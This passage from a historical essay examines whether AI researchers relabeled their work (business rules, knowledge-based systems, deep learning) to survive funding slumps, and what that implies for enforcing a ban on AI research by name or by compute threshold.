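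Some general research did continue under a stated military purpose. Carnegie Mellon's HEARSAY-II divided its knowledge of speech among separate programs, which shared their partial conclusions through a common database called a "blackboard". Researchers later used this design to interpret images and protein structures, and in HASP/SIAP, a system that identified ships from underwater sound. The MITRE Corporation compared HASP/SIAP with two expert sonar analysts. Nilsson quotes MITRE's conclusion from one experiment that the system understood the scene as well as one analyst and more thoroughly than the other. A claim of "potential" military relevance could therefore turn out to be true even when the researchers mainly cared about something else.

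Speech research also survived outside DARPA. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon during the program, went to IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Changing employers let them continue this work without relabeling it. DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing Initiative, and gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986.

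### Who decided what was relevant

The 1970 law left the judgment of military relevance to the Secretary of Defense, but no Secretary could personally examine every project in a research budget of several billion dollars. In practice, the managers of ARPA's computing office chose what to fund and then explained its military value to their superiors and to Congress. Relevance was therefore a weak test whenever a manager liked the research, because the person best able to notice a poor justification was often the one who needed it to be accepted.

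Managers and researchers also came from the same small community. Licklider's career is the obvious example. He and Newell helped set the targets for the speech program, and Newell's own university became a main contractor in it. Cordell Green, who had worked in ARPA's computing office before returning to research, told the 1978 meeting that the field needed "Enlightened Management". He suggested sending Nilsson to Washington for ten years to guarantee everyone a fixed level of funding.

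How strictly DARPA tested research for military relevance depended on who applied the test. George Heilmeier, who had managed research at the electronics company RCA, became director in the mid-1970s, after the Defense Department's panel had raised doubts about AI, and the agency's emphasis on relevance grew. By 1978 the difficulty may have been with the project managers instead. The funders at the meeting claimed that Robert Fossum, the director at the time, was personally interested in supporting basic AI research, and that his project managers were more nervous about it than he was, "through habituation". The funders planned to go to Fossum directly. Their account is secondhand and they wanted the money, but it fits the dates of the two laws. Managers could keep demanding military relevance out of habit after Congress had relaxed the rule.

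A pause that allowed AI research for medicine but banned general-purpose research would depend on a similar judgment. Planning, vision and language are useful for many things, so a laboratory could usually find a permitted purpose that required the research it already wanted to do. A reviewer who checked only whether the purpose was genuine would have correctly approved SRI's repair adviser. To catch the general research in it, the reviewer would have had to ask what else the planning program could be used for. The reviewer would also have to be someone who did not want the project to go ahead.

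### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh's main evidence against a first AI winter is that the field kept growing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group on AI called SIGART. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what people usually consider the worst years of the first winter, it had about 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in books also rose through the 1970s.

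Other evidence supports this. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh counted seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Four of their eight authors worked at SRI, the laboratory hurt by the move away from robotics.

These figures measure interest better than funding. Joining SIGART did not require a grant or a research job, and its bulletin described many people in the field as researchers and developers working elsewhere who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could therefore triple while the best-funded laboratories lost support. Haigh accepts that something like this happened. A summary of an interview with him by the podcast network TWiT describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and traces the idea of a general freeze to insiders at a few privileged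 laboratories.

The National Research Council writes that DARPA's AI money for those same three universities "did not cease or even diminish much", although the demands attached to it grew. Its chapter relies largely on published accounts and interviews, and Haigh does not give budgets for the three laboratories, so neither source establishes how much they lost. The losses at SRI's robotics program and in speech research are better documented.

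This evidence makes it hard to believe that AI researchers generally had to hide that they worked on AI. Singularity Weblog's *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter* repeats a common version of the story, in which funding dwindled in the late 1970s and early 1980s and AI research "went underground". But SRI published its reports on LADDER as technical notes of its "AI Center", and in 1979 the field founded a national association with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. Researchers changed the purpose they gave for their work, but DARPA knew it was paying for AI. Some individuals may have dropped the label altogether, since membership figures would miss them, but if many did, even more people adopted it.

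## After the expert-systems collapse: business rules, agents and informatics

In the late 1980s people had more reason to avoid the name "artificial intelligence" than in the 1970s, because customers and investors lost interest as well as government funders. Popular histories often say that researchers kept their money by using other names, such as informatics, knowledge-based systems, business rules, intelligent agents, cognitive systems and computational intelligence. Most versions also include machine learning, which has a separate history. The good evidence of renaming in the United States mostly concerns companies that sold software, although the histories often attribute it to university researchers.

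### The boom and the collapse

In the 1980s, people had often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence", according to Communications of the ACM. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, known as the father of expert systems, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

For a few years, though, the older name also attracted money. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the startups of the period, describes IntelliGenetics, which sold software for genetic engineering. In December 1983 it became the first AI company to sell shares to the public, raising $9 million. The next summer it changed its name to IntelliCorp because it was moving from genetics to general tools for building expert systems. Forecasts made in 1986 put the AI market of 1990 at between $2 billion and $12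 billion, but actual revenues averaged around $400 million.

The makers of specialized hardware failed early. Most American AI researchers wrote in Lisp, a programming language that ordinary computers of the time ran slowly. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), both founded to sell a design from MIT's AI laboratory, made computers designed to run it. The market for these machines was worth $200 million in 1986, and Symbolics had 58% of it. But general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun cost much less and were becoming fast enough to run Lisp. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. By then the price of a Symbolics machine had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

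Expert systems also turned out to be expensive to maintain. The most famous was XCON, originally called R1, which worked out how to assemble the parts of each computer ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But DEC's products kept changing, and Wright (1993) cites a company estimate that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge in XCON changed every year. XCON grew from 480 rules to about 6,000. If half of those change in a year, that means revising about 12 rules every working day. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar.

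DARPA was losing interest at the same time. It had based its Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding sharply. Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the standard history of the program, mentions talk of a second initiative. Instead, a government-wide effort in high-performance computing absorbed the original initiative, and the emphasis on AI disappeared. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* dates this to about 1990 and describes the new effort as built around supercomputers and networks. This was a redirection imposed by the funder, unless AI groups managed to present their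 old work as a use for supercomputers.

### Where the list of names comes from

The list usually rests on two sources. One is an October 2005 New York Times article by the technology reporter John Markoff. In the sentence people quote, Markoff wrote that at AI's low point some computer scientists and software engineers avoided the term for fear of being seen as "wild-eyed dreamers". The sentence is fair evidence that people avoided the name, but it gives reputation as the motive and does not identify a person, a project or a substitute term.

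The other source is *The Brain Makers*, a 1994 history of the AI business by Harvey Newquist, a trade columnist and newsletter publisher. The list is often presented as what researchers were doing in the mid-2000s, which a 1994 book can't confirm. The book is also mainly about companies. In a review titled *The Great 1980s AI Bubble*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) complained that research laboratories were "simply not on Harvey Newquist's beat". Moravec wrote that Newquist had learned about Stanford through the companies Feigenbaum founded, and had dismissed a major research program at Carnegie Mellon that continued vigorously through the 1980s.

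Accounts of the renaming usually cite page 423 of the book. Phillips cites pages 421 to 423 for the decline of IntelliCorp, so the passage probably concerns a software company and its customers. That would make it poor evidence about research grant applications.

More recent testimony has a similar weakness. *AI By Any Other Name* (2005), an editorial in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal, said that putting "AI" in a product's name had become the best way to kill it, and that vendors kept using the technology "while avoiding the AI label". It mentioned fraud detection, network security and airfare searches, but no product that changed its name.

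Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, comes closest to the popular claim. Senator writes that during AI winters, research proposals avoid the term AI and use synonyms such as "machine intelligence", or related terms such as "decision support" and "optimization". The description is general, with no date or example proposal, and its terms are not the ones on the popular list.

There is better evidence that investors cared about the name. Phillips writes that most financiers avoided "artificial intelligence" firms in the early 1990s. Some had been wary even during the boom. At an MIT colloquium in 1983, the investment banker William Janeway said that only some pieces of AI's future should be financed, and that these "may be the ones that by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence". As late as 2007, the Economist quoted Alex Castro as saying that the terms "voice recognition"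 and "artificial intelligence" both put investors off by reminding them of systems that had not worked as promised.

### The six names

The table gives an example and its date for each name, the most likely reason people used the name, and the strength of the evidence that they chose it to get money for AI work.

| Name | Dated case | Reason | Evidence of a money motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | Neuron Data and Platinum Technology, both by 1999 | Selling to ordinary business customers | Fairly good for sales, none for research grants |
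| Knowledge-based systems | Britain's IKBS program, 1983; an anonymous American company, 1984 | Avoiding association with Lighthill; lowering expectations | Good for Britain, weak for the United States |
| Informatics | University of Edinburgh, 1998 | Merging several departments | Weak |
| Intelligent agents | Russell and Norvig's textbook, 1995 | Giving AI a unifying theme | None, since the book was called *Artificial Intelligence* |
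| Cognitive systems | DARPA, 2002 | Naming a new research program | Weak |
| Computational intelligence | IEEE congress, 1994 | Grouping methods outside rule-based AI | Weak |

Only the first two rows have much support, and the case for knowledge-based systems depends mostly on evidence from Britain. Business rules are the best American example.

### How expert systems became business rules

Neuron Data, founded in California in 1984, sold an expert-system *shell* called Nexpert. A shell supplies the software that applies an expert system's rules, and customers write the rules. Neuron Data did well for its industry, partly because it wrote Nexpert in C, a common programming language, and made it run on many kinds of computer. It eventually had more than 10,000 licensees, and renamed the product "Elements Expert". By 1999 the company described its products as "business rules solutions" for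 websites and other automated systems.

Another company was called the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, or AICorp. It started in 1975 and first sold software for querying databases in ordinary English, then added an expert-system shell in 1988. In 1992 it merged with a competitor, Aion, and the combined company called itself Trinzic. Platinum Technology took over Trinzic in 1995 and by 1999 was selling Aion as a tool for developing business rules.

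AICorp's name change is weak evidence that the company dropped "AI" because the term had become a liability. AICorp raised $21.4 million from public investors in June 1990, well into the slump, with "AI" still in its name, and merging companies often choose a new name anyway. The change in how Platinum described the product is better evidence of relabeling.

Thomas Haigh gives a partly technical reason for the new vocabulary. In Communications of the ACM, he writes that in the 1990s the basic idea of the expert system was "rebranded as business logic" as companies spread their software over several connected computers. One computer might run the screens employees used, another the database, and a third the rules for approving a loan or pricing an order. Companies that divided their systems this way needed a name for the third part, and "expert system" suggested a separate program for a specialist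 to consult.

A new name was not enough for many of the other companies. Phillips found that their customers often had no Lisp programmers, could not easily connect the tools to existing databases, and needed far more help than expected. Inference, which had made a leading shell, moved into software that helped call-center staff answer customers' questions. IntelliCorp had turned to business planning software by 1999, and the Carnegie Group became largely a consulting business. These three companies kept some of their people and methods but changed their products, so they are cases of redirection.

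Phillips interviewed more than twenty people from the industry but also relied heavily on Newquist's book, so the two sources are not fully independent. The press releases and company websites that Phillips quotes are better evidence of what the firms called their products, but they provide less evidence of why the firms chose those names.

### The same rule in both kinds of product

A small example can show how much of the software stayed the same. American Express used an expert system called Authorizer's Assistant to help decide whether to approve credit card purchases. Its first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Suppose that one of the rules was the following (this one is invented):

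*If the account is less than 90 days old, and the purchase is more than five times the customer's usual amount, refer the purchase to a member of staff.*

In CLIPS, a shell that NASA wrote in the 1980s as a substitute for Inference's product, a programmer could write it like this:

```
(defrule refer-unusual-purchase
  (account (id ?a) (age-days ?d) (usual-amount ?u))
  (purchase (id ?p) (account ?a) (amount ?x))
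  (test (< ?d 90))
  (test (> ?x (* 5 ?u)))
  =>
  (assert (decision (purchase ?p) (action refer))))
```

The words that start with question marks are variables, and the arrow separates the conditions from the action. If a customer with a 40-day-old account usually spends $120 and now tries to spend $900, the shell does the following:

1. It finds an account and a purchase that have the same account number.
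2. It checks that 40 is less than 90, and that $900 is more than 5 × $120, or $600.
3. Both conditions hold, so it puts the rule on a list of rules that are ready to run.
4. It chooses a rule from the list and carries out the action, which here records a new fact: refer this purchase.
5. It checks whether the new fact satisfies the conditions of any other rule, and continues until no rule is left to run.

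A business-rules product of the late 1990s might have let the bank write something more like this:

```
rule ReferUnusualPurchase
  if   account.ageInDays < 90
  and  purchase.amount > 5 * account.usualAmount
  then purchase.decision = "refer"
```

The software gives the same answer for the $900 purchase and can reach it through the same five steps. The rules are still separate from the program that applies them, so the bank can change 90 days to 60 without rewriting anything else. Several business-rules products even kept the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s to avoid rechecking every rule whenever one fact changed.

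The two versions differ mostly in how people used the software. A specialist called a knowledge engineer would have written the first after interviewing experienced credit staff. The second is simple enough for a business analyst to read and perhaps edit. It also takes the account details directly from the bank's systems, and another program can call it thousands of times an hour without anybody noticing.

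Some of AI's original ambition did disappear. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that helped doctors choose antibiotics, used rules that led only to probable conclusions. For a patient with meningitis that might be bacterial, one rule counted serious burns and a stained sample showing no organisms as "suggestive evidence" that a particular bacterium could be responsible. MYCIN had to weigh such clues, as a doctor would. A bank's referral policy doesn't require this, because the bank can decide what the policy is.

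"Business rules" was therefore mainly a new name for the software that applied the rules. Research on how to capture uncertain human judgment did not continue under that name. A ban on "expert systems" would not have covered the second version of the rule. A ban on all software that applies separately stored if-then rules would have covered both versions, along with a great deal of ordinary business software that nobody had thought of as AI.

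### Names with other explanations

Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory left "AI" out of its name, but not to survive a funding cut. It grew out of Feigenbaum's Heuristic Programming Project and had its new name by the mid-1980s, during the boom. Feigenbaum was then campaigning for a large national program, which he described as "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". The term "knowledge systems" may well have helped him raise money.

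"Medical informatics" is also too old to be a label invented after the collapse. The field held an international congress in 1974, and Edward Shortliffe, the main developer of MYCIN, founded Stanford's graduate program in medical information sciences in 1982. Medical AI had a lasting place in the field, and some researchers may have found grants easier to get there after the collapse. Others kept the name "artificial intelligence", as did the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, which started in 1989 just as the slump was setting in.

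Edinburgh's School of Informatics dates from 1998, so it at least falls within the slump. The university created it by merging its Department of Artificial Intelligence with computer science and cognitive science. "Informatics" is close to the usual word for computer science in several European languages, and it covered all three subjects. The school continued to offer degrees in artificial intelligence. A merged department can still keep "artificial intelligence" in its name, though. A few years later, MIT merged its AI laboratory with its Laboratory for Computer Science and called the result the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

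The term "intelligent agents" became popular partly through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. They defined an *agent* as anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so even a thermostat is a very simple agent. The idea connected AI with economics and operations research, which also study how to choose well with incomplete information. Outside universities, people imagined software agents that would search computer networks for good deals. Russell and Norvig weren't using the term to hide that their work was AI, since they put "Artificial Intelligence" in the book's title, though a startup might have preferred "agents" to "AI" when talking to investors.

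The other two names on the list can also be explained without disguise. In 2002 DARPA's computing office adopted "cognitive systems" for research on computers that could reason and learn. Officials may have liked a phrase without AI's history, but the office's director, Ronald Brachman, became president of the main American AI society the following year. "Computational intelligence" spread after the engineering society IEEE held a world congress on it in 1994. The term covered neural networks, evolutionary methods and fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Many researchers wanted to distinguish these methods from rule-based AI, so they had a scientific reason for a separate name, whatever they thought about AI's reputation.

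The National Research Council observed in 1999 that some researchers interested in machine intelligence do not consider themselves AI researchers. IBM's speech recognition group, for example, did not treat its work as AI in the 1970s, although ARPA was funding speech recognition as AI at the time.

The name "artificial intelligence" may itself have been a product of relabeling. John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 grant proposal and later wrote, in a remark quoted in lecture slides by Haigh, that he had done so partly to escape association with "cybernetics". Bender (2026) argues that McCarthy and his coauthors also wanted a term that would tie together their varied interests and appeal to their funder.

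### How much AI research stopped

Whatever people called their work, there was less demand for it after 1987. Conference attendance fell until about 1999. Haigh also points to the phrase "expert systems", which was as common in books as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s and then fell even faster. Grants became harder to get, which meant fewer places for graduate students and postdocs. But Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses, or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other parts of computer science. The slump was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

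An invented example shows how far such counts could mislead, since they mix lost work with renamed work. Suppose that 100 groups say they work on AI, and ten years later only 30 do. If no new groups have formed, then

groups closed + groups redirected + groups renamed = 70.

Suppose 70 of 100 AI groups stop calling their work AI. If 60 of them closed, 5 changed subject and 5 only changed their name, 35 groups are still doing AI research. If 20 closed, 10 changed subject and 40 only changed their name, 70 groups are still doing it. The number of groups using the label falls by 70% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have to follow individual groups and compare their work before and after.

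Conference attendance figures can also miss researchers who only switched to meetings that aren't counted. In the 1980s two general meetings dominated the field, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision. A data mining conference began in 1995 with the sponsorship of the main American AI society and became independent in 1999, the year AI conference attendance was lowest.

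Senator counted words in paper titles at a conference on working applications of AI, which allows a more direct check for renaming. If authors were replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge-based systems", "expert" should become rarer in the titles and "knowledge" more common.

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
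| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

In 1992, researchers seem to have switched from "expert" to "knowledge" in their titles, but the pattern didn't last. The share of titles with "expert" fell from 29% in 1989–1991 to 19% in 1992–1996, while the share with "knowledge" rose only from 18% to 20%. The numbers are small, and the people most anxious to avoid the term "Artificial Intelligence" would be missing, because the conference had it in its name. Still, there is little sign of a general switch among those who stayed.

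Titles were an unreliable guide to a paper's subject even in the boom years, when nobody had a reason to hide it. According to Senator's figures, the organizers of the main American AI conferences of 1983 and 1984 placed 25 papers in a category called "expert systems". Only eight had the word "expert" in the title, so a title search for that word would have missed about two thirds of them.

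## Neural networks under the names machine learning and deep learning

Mainstream AI had dropped neural networks, the method behind today's AI systems, before the slump began, so people who worked on them had little claim to the "AI" label even while it attracted money. Popular lists of the names AI researchers adopted after 1987 often include "machine learning", which is partly wrong for this group. In the late 1990s "neural networks" became an unpopular name too, and some of these researchers replaced it with "deep learning".

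### How AI lost neural networks

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, with numbers called weights on the connections between them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and sends a signal on. Training uses many examples to adjust these weights, also called parameters, so nobody writes rules for the task. By contrast, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, describe symbolic AI as reasoning with hand-designed rules that operate on hand-designed symbols.

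The US military paid for the most famous early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s, a machine for recognizing images. It had a 400-pixel camera, a single layer of 512 adjustable weights, and eight outputs.

A single layer cannot learn some very simple patterns. Suppose a unit with two inputs should switch on only when exactly one of them is on. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and switches on if the total exceeds a cutoff. With both inputs off, the total is zero, so the cutoff must be zero or more. Each input must switch the unit on by itself, so each weight must exceed the cutoff. But then the two weights together also exceed the cutoff, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

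Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out limits of this kind in a 1969 book. Adding layers removes these limits, but researchers then had no good way to train the extra layers. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, began his graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972. He recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that the field took the book to mean neural networks were hopeless, but says, "It didn't actually say that." Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had meanwhile persuaded most of the field that intelligence consists of processing symbols. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. Yet McCarthy's 1955 proposal, which gave AI its name, listed "neuron nets" among its topics.

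Some researchers seem to have relabeled their work at this point, well before the slump of 1987. Yann LeCun, who later developed a kind of neural network for images at Bell Labs, described this in an interview with Mitchell for *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field. He said people who had worked on perceptrons "kept working on the same stuff" and "just changed the name". Bernard Widrow of Stanford called his branch "adaptive filters". Others chose "statistical pattern recognition", which LeCun thought sounded much more serious. LeCun only began reading this literature around 1980, so he has no first-hand knowledge of anyone's motives. He is a better source on what he read as a student, and he recalls that one of Hinton's papers used coded language to avoid the taboo on neural networks.

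### The NIPS titles of 2000

Neural networks became respectable again after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation. This method works backward from the error in the output to calculate how to change the weights in every layer. A conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS) began in 1987. By 1996 the company NCR was building Bell Labs' digit recognition into machines that read checks.

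By then, though, researchers were moving to other methods. Support vector machines separate two groups of examples by the widest possible gap, and Bayesian networks represent how the probability of one thing depends on others. The best-known evidence of a penalty on the old name comes from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft. The paper reports that the organizers of NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, pointed out in 2000 that "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods (which approximate hard probability calculations) were positively correlated with it.

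The finding rests on two sentences in the introduction to a paper about handwriting. Simard and his coauthors cited no source and gave neither the number of papers nor the size of the correlation. They also wanted to persuade readers that the field was neglecting neural networks. Still, the organizers could have known, since they had both the rejected and the accepted submissions.

Even an exact figure would not show that the name caused the rejections. In an invented example, reviewers ignore titles and accept 20% of routine applications and 50% of papers with new theory.

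| Words in title | Routine applications | New theory | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neural networks" | 16 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 26 of 100 |
| "Support vector machines" | 4 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 44 of 100 |

The neural network papers do much worse, but an author who changed only the title would gain nothing. To measure the effect of the name itself, the organizers would have had to send reviewers the same papers under different titles.

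Researchers disagree about whether neural networks deserved their decline. Hinton, as quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, said that in the 1990s other methods were easier for a novice to apply and "did as well or better" on many problems. LeCun told Mitchell that neural networks performed very well, and that people abandoned them because the theory behind the alternatives was more satisfying. The handwriting results that Simard and colleagues collected fit Hinton's view better. On a standard test of 10,000 digits, the best support vector machine in their comparison made about 60 mistakes and the best earlier neural network about 70. Their own network made about 40. They thought research had slowed because people believed that training a neural network took "arcane black magic".

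The rejections affected what people worked on. In an interview reported in KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal recalled that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks. He said they were afraid that conferences would reject their papers, which happened "quite a bit". LeCun left the subject for about five years after 1996 and worked on compressing scanned documents for the internet, partly because the breakup of AT&T had cut his group off from the engineers who sold the check readers. These are cases of redirection, because a student who chose support vector machines instead was doing different research, so the unpopularity of neural networks reduced the amount of work on them.

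A better title would not always have helped. In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper to the main computer vision conference on labeling every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belonged to. The system matched or beat the best existing results and ran 50 times faster than its closest competitor. LeCun says that all three reviews were very negative, mostly because the reviewers had never heard of the method and didn't believe it could work so well. One reviewer asked why he wanted the network to learn features that he could design by hand. A machine learning conference accepted the paper, but the vision reviewers had objected to its method, which LeCun could hardly have hidden from anyone who read it.

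### Where "deep learning" came from

The revival depended partly on a patient funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Hinton directed its program on "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception" from 2004 to 2013, according to CIFAR's profile *Geoffrey Hinton*. LeCun and Bengio also took part. LeCun says that the group explicitly aimed to make machine learning researchers interested in neural networks again, and that this took about ten years. The program's name mentioned neither AI nor machine learning, but it hardly disguised the work, since CIFAR had put one of the world's best-known neural network researchers in charge.

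The group's first notable success was a way to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time. The first layer learns to pick out simple features of the data, the second does the same with those features, and so on. The word "deep" soon appeared in the titles of their talks. At CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), held in Toronto that August, Hinton spoke on "deep generative models" and Bengio on "Deep Architectures for Baby AI".

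That December the group held a meeting on deep learning alongside NIPS. LeCun told Mitchell that NIPS had refused to accept it as an official workshop, so the group used CIFAR's money to hold a "pirate workshop", and that hundreds of people came. But the NIPS organizers did advertise the meeting on the conference's website, in *Neuro-Thursday*, with free admission and a bus afterward to the official workshops.

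The name "deep learning" took a few years to settle. A 2009 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was titled "Learning Feature Hierarchies" and referred readers to the 2007 deep learning workshop. In 2010, a NIPS workshop used both names in its title, *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Its organizers also counted as deep learning some methods based on sparse coding, which describes each input with a few features from a large learned set.

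LeCun says "we had rebranded" the neural network approach because neural networks were a subject of mockery, and adds that the group also wanted to broaden its scope a little. Nobody remembers who thought of the phrase "deep learning". But it also had a technical meaning from the start. The announcement of the 2007 meeting defined deep architectures as "composed of multiple levels of non-linear operations", with many-layered neural networks as one example. In *Yoshua Bengio interview*, Bengio recalls starting work on deep networks in the early 2000s because he suspected, but could not yet prove, that a deeper network should be more powerful.

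"Deep learning" was both a rebranding and a technical term, and how much of each depended on the work. Training a network one layer at a time was new, but LeCun already had good results by 1989 with convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. The network that Simard and his coauthors described in 2003, under the unpopular name "neural network", had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones, and the 2007 definition would have covered it. A larger convolutional network by Hinton and two students won the ImageNet image recognition competition in 2012, which convinced most of the field. By then researchers had found that they could train all the layers at once, but they kept the name that layer-by-layer training had made popular.

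Most of this testimony comes from three friends who shared the credit and the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Switzerland, complains in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that they cite one another heavily and neglect earlier inventors. The three may also have exaggerated how badly others treated them. LeCun seems to have had less reason to invent the rebranding, since it makes the new name look less impressive.

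### A separate community

Haigh offers another explanation of why so few of these people called their work AI. He draws on the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who found that many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s already saw their work as pattern recognition or machine learning. Mendon-Plasek argues that pattern recognition was never just a branch of AI and always had a largely separate research community, much of it in engineering schools. On this view, most of these people weren't relabeling their work, because they had never called it AI.

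Later events fit this account well. NIPS grew much larger than the main American AI conference. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists onto its program committee, but few were interested. Machine learning had also fared badly inside official AI programs, such as Britain's IKBS.

But the separation was never complete. Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the people now remembered as the founders of AI, Minsky had worked on neural networks himself, and Hinton's doctorate was in artificial intelligence. LeCun's story about adaptive filters also suggests that some of the separate names began as replacements. Haigh thinks both that the slump had given "artificial intelligence" a stigma and that neural network researchers felt more comfortable away from societies where symbolic AI dominated.

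"AI" and "neural networks" had bad reputations at different times, and distinguishing the two resolves much of the disagreement. Neural network researchers mostly didn't use the name "AI" because they belonged to a separate community. "Deep learning" replaced "neural networks", which had a bad reputation among machine learning researchers. Bengio put "AI" in the title of a 2007 talk, so he can't have been very worried about that term. "AI" became more widely used for this work after the work succeeded. LeCun says that in 2013 Facebook wanted to invest in what not everyone yet called AI.

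### The preference reverses

*Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts* (Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière, 2019) compared the words in accepted and rejected papers after neural networks had regained favor, using 12,364 manuscripts, mostly preprints posted between 2007 and 2017. Words beginning with "learn", "neural", "gradient" and "train" were more typical of accepted papers, while "logic", "rule", "system" and "knowledge" were more typical of rejected ones. Two of the words typical of rejected papers appear in "knowledge-based systems", the name British officials had used to fund AI in 1983 because it sounded safer.

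This study has the same weakness as the remark about NIPS, as Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière acknowledge. Reviewers who wanted high scores on standard tests would have favored neural networks under any name. The true decision was also unknown for most of the preprints, so the study counted a preprint as accepted if it matched a paper that a major conference had published. By that measure, 36% of the preprints filed under machine learning were accepted, but only 10% of those filed under artificial intelligence. Pooling the two groups would make machine learning vocabulary look successful even if reviewers ignored it. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière still found some of the same patterns when they looked at each source separately. Titles alone predicted the outcome only somewhat better than chance, and introductions predicted it better, which suggests that a paper's subject mattered more than its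 label.

### What a ban on AI research would have missed

If a government had banned "artificial intelligence research" in 2005 and enforced the ban by name, it would have stopped a good deal of work on logic and planning but missed most of NIPS and the whole CIFAR program. Researchers there were developing the methods behind today's most capable systems.

Naming the methods would have worked better, but only if the right ones were named. *It used to be called big data* (2016) explains that machine learning includes many kinds of algorithm, and that deep learning is only the kind that uses many-layered neural networks. A ban on deep learning would not cover the rest of machine learning, and it would have to define how many layers count as deep. A ban on every program that adjusts its own weights from data would be much harder to escape by renaming, but it would also cover Widrow's adaptive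 filters, which LeCun credits with making modems and mobile communication possible.

A limit on training compute would not have caught this research either. The network of Simard and colleagues needed roughly 300,000 multiplications to read one digit. Training takes about three times as much work per image, and each multiplication comes with an addition, so each image takes about 1.8 million operations. Assuming 500 passes through 50,000 training images, the total is about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, which a single H100 running at full speed could do in about a twentieth of a second. A reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP is 200 million times higher.

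## Restrictions by name: Total Information Awareness and keyword screening of grants

The US government has restricted research by name at least twice. In 2003 Congress cut off money for a data-analysis program called Total Information Awareness (TIA) and any successor. In 2025 federal agencies searched tens of thousands of grants for words that the new administration associated with diversity programs and other causes it opposed. Some work continued under different wording in both cases. But Congress had probably allowed much of the TIA work that continued, and in 2025 the funding agency often asked for the new wording itself.

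### The ban on Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, and his friend Brian Sharkey proposed that the Pentagon build an early-warning system for terrorism. It would search government databases and people's personal records for signs of a planned attack. DARPA agreed to host the program, called Total Information Awareness, and in 2002 hired Poindexter to run it. Privacy advocates objected strongly. By July 2003 the program's name had changed to "Terrorism Information Awareness", which sounded narrower and kept the same initials.

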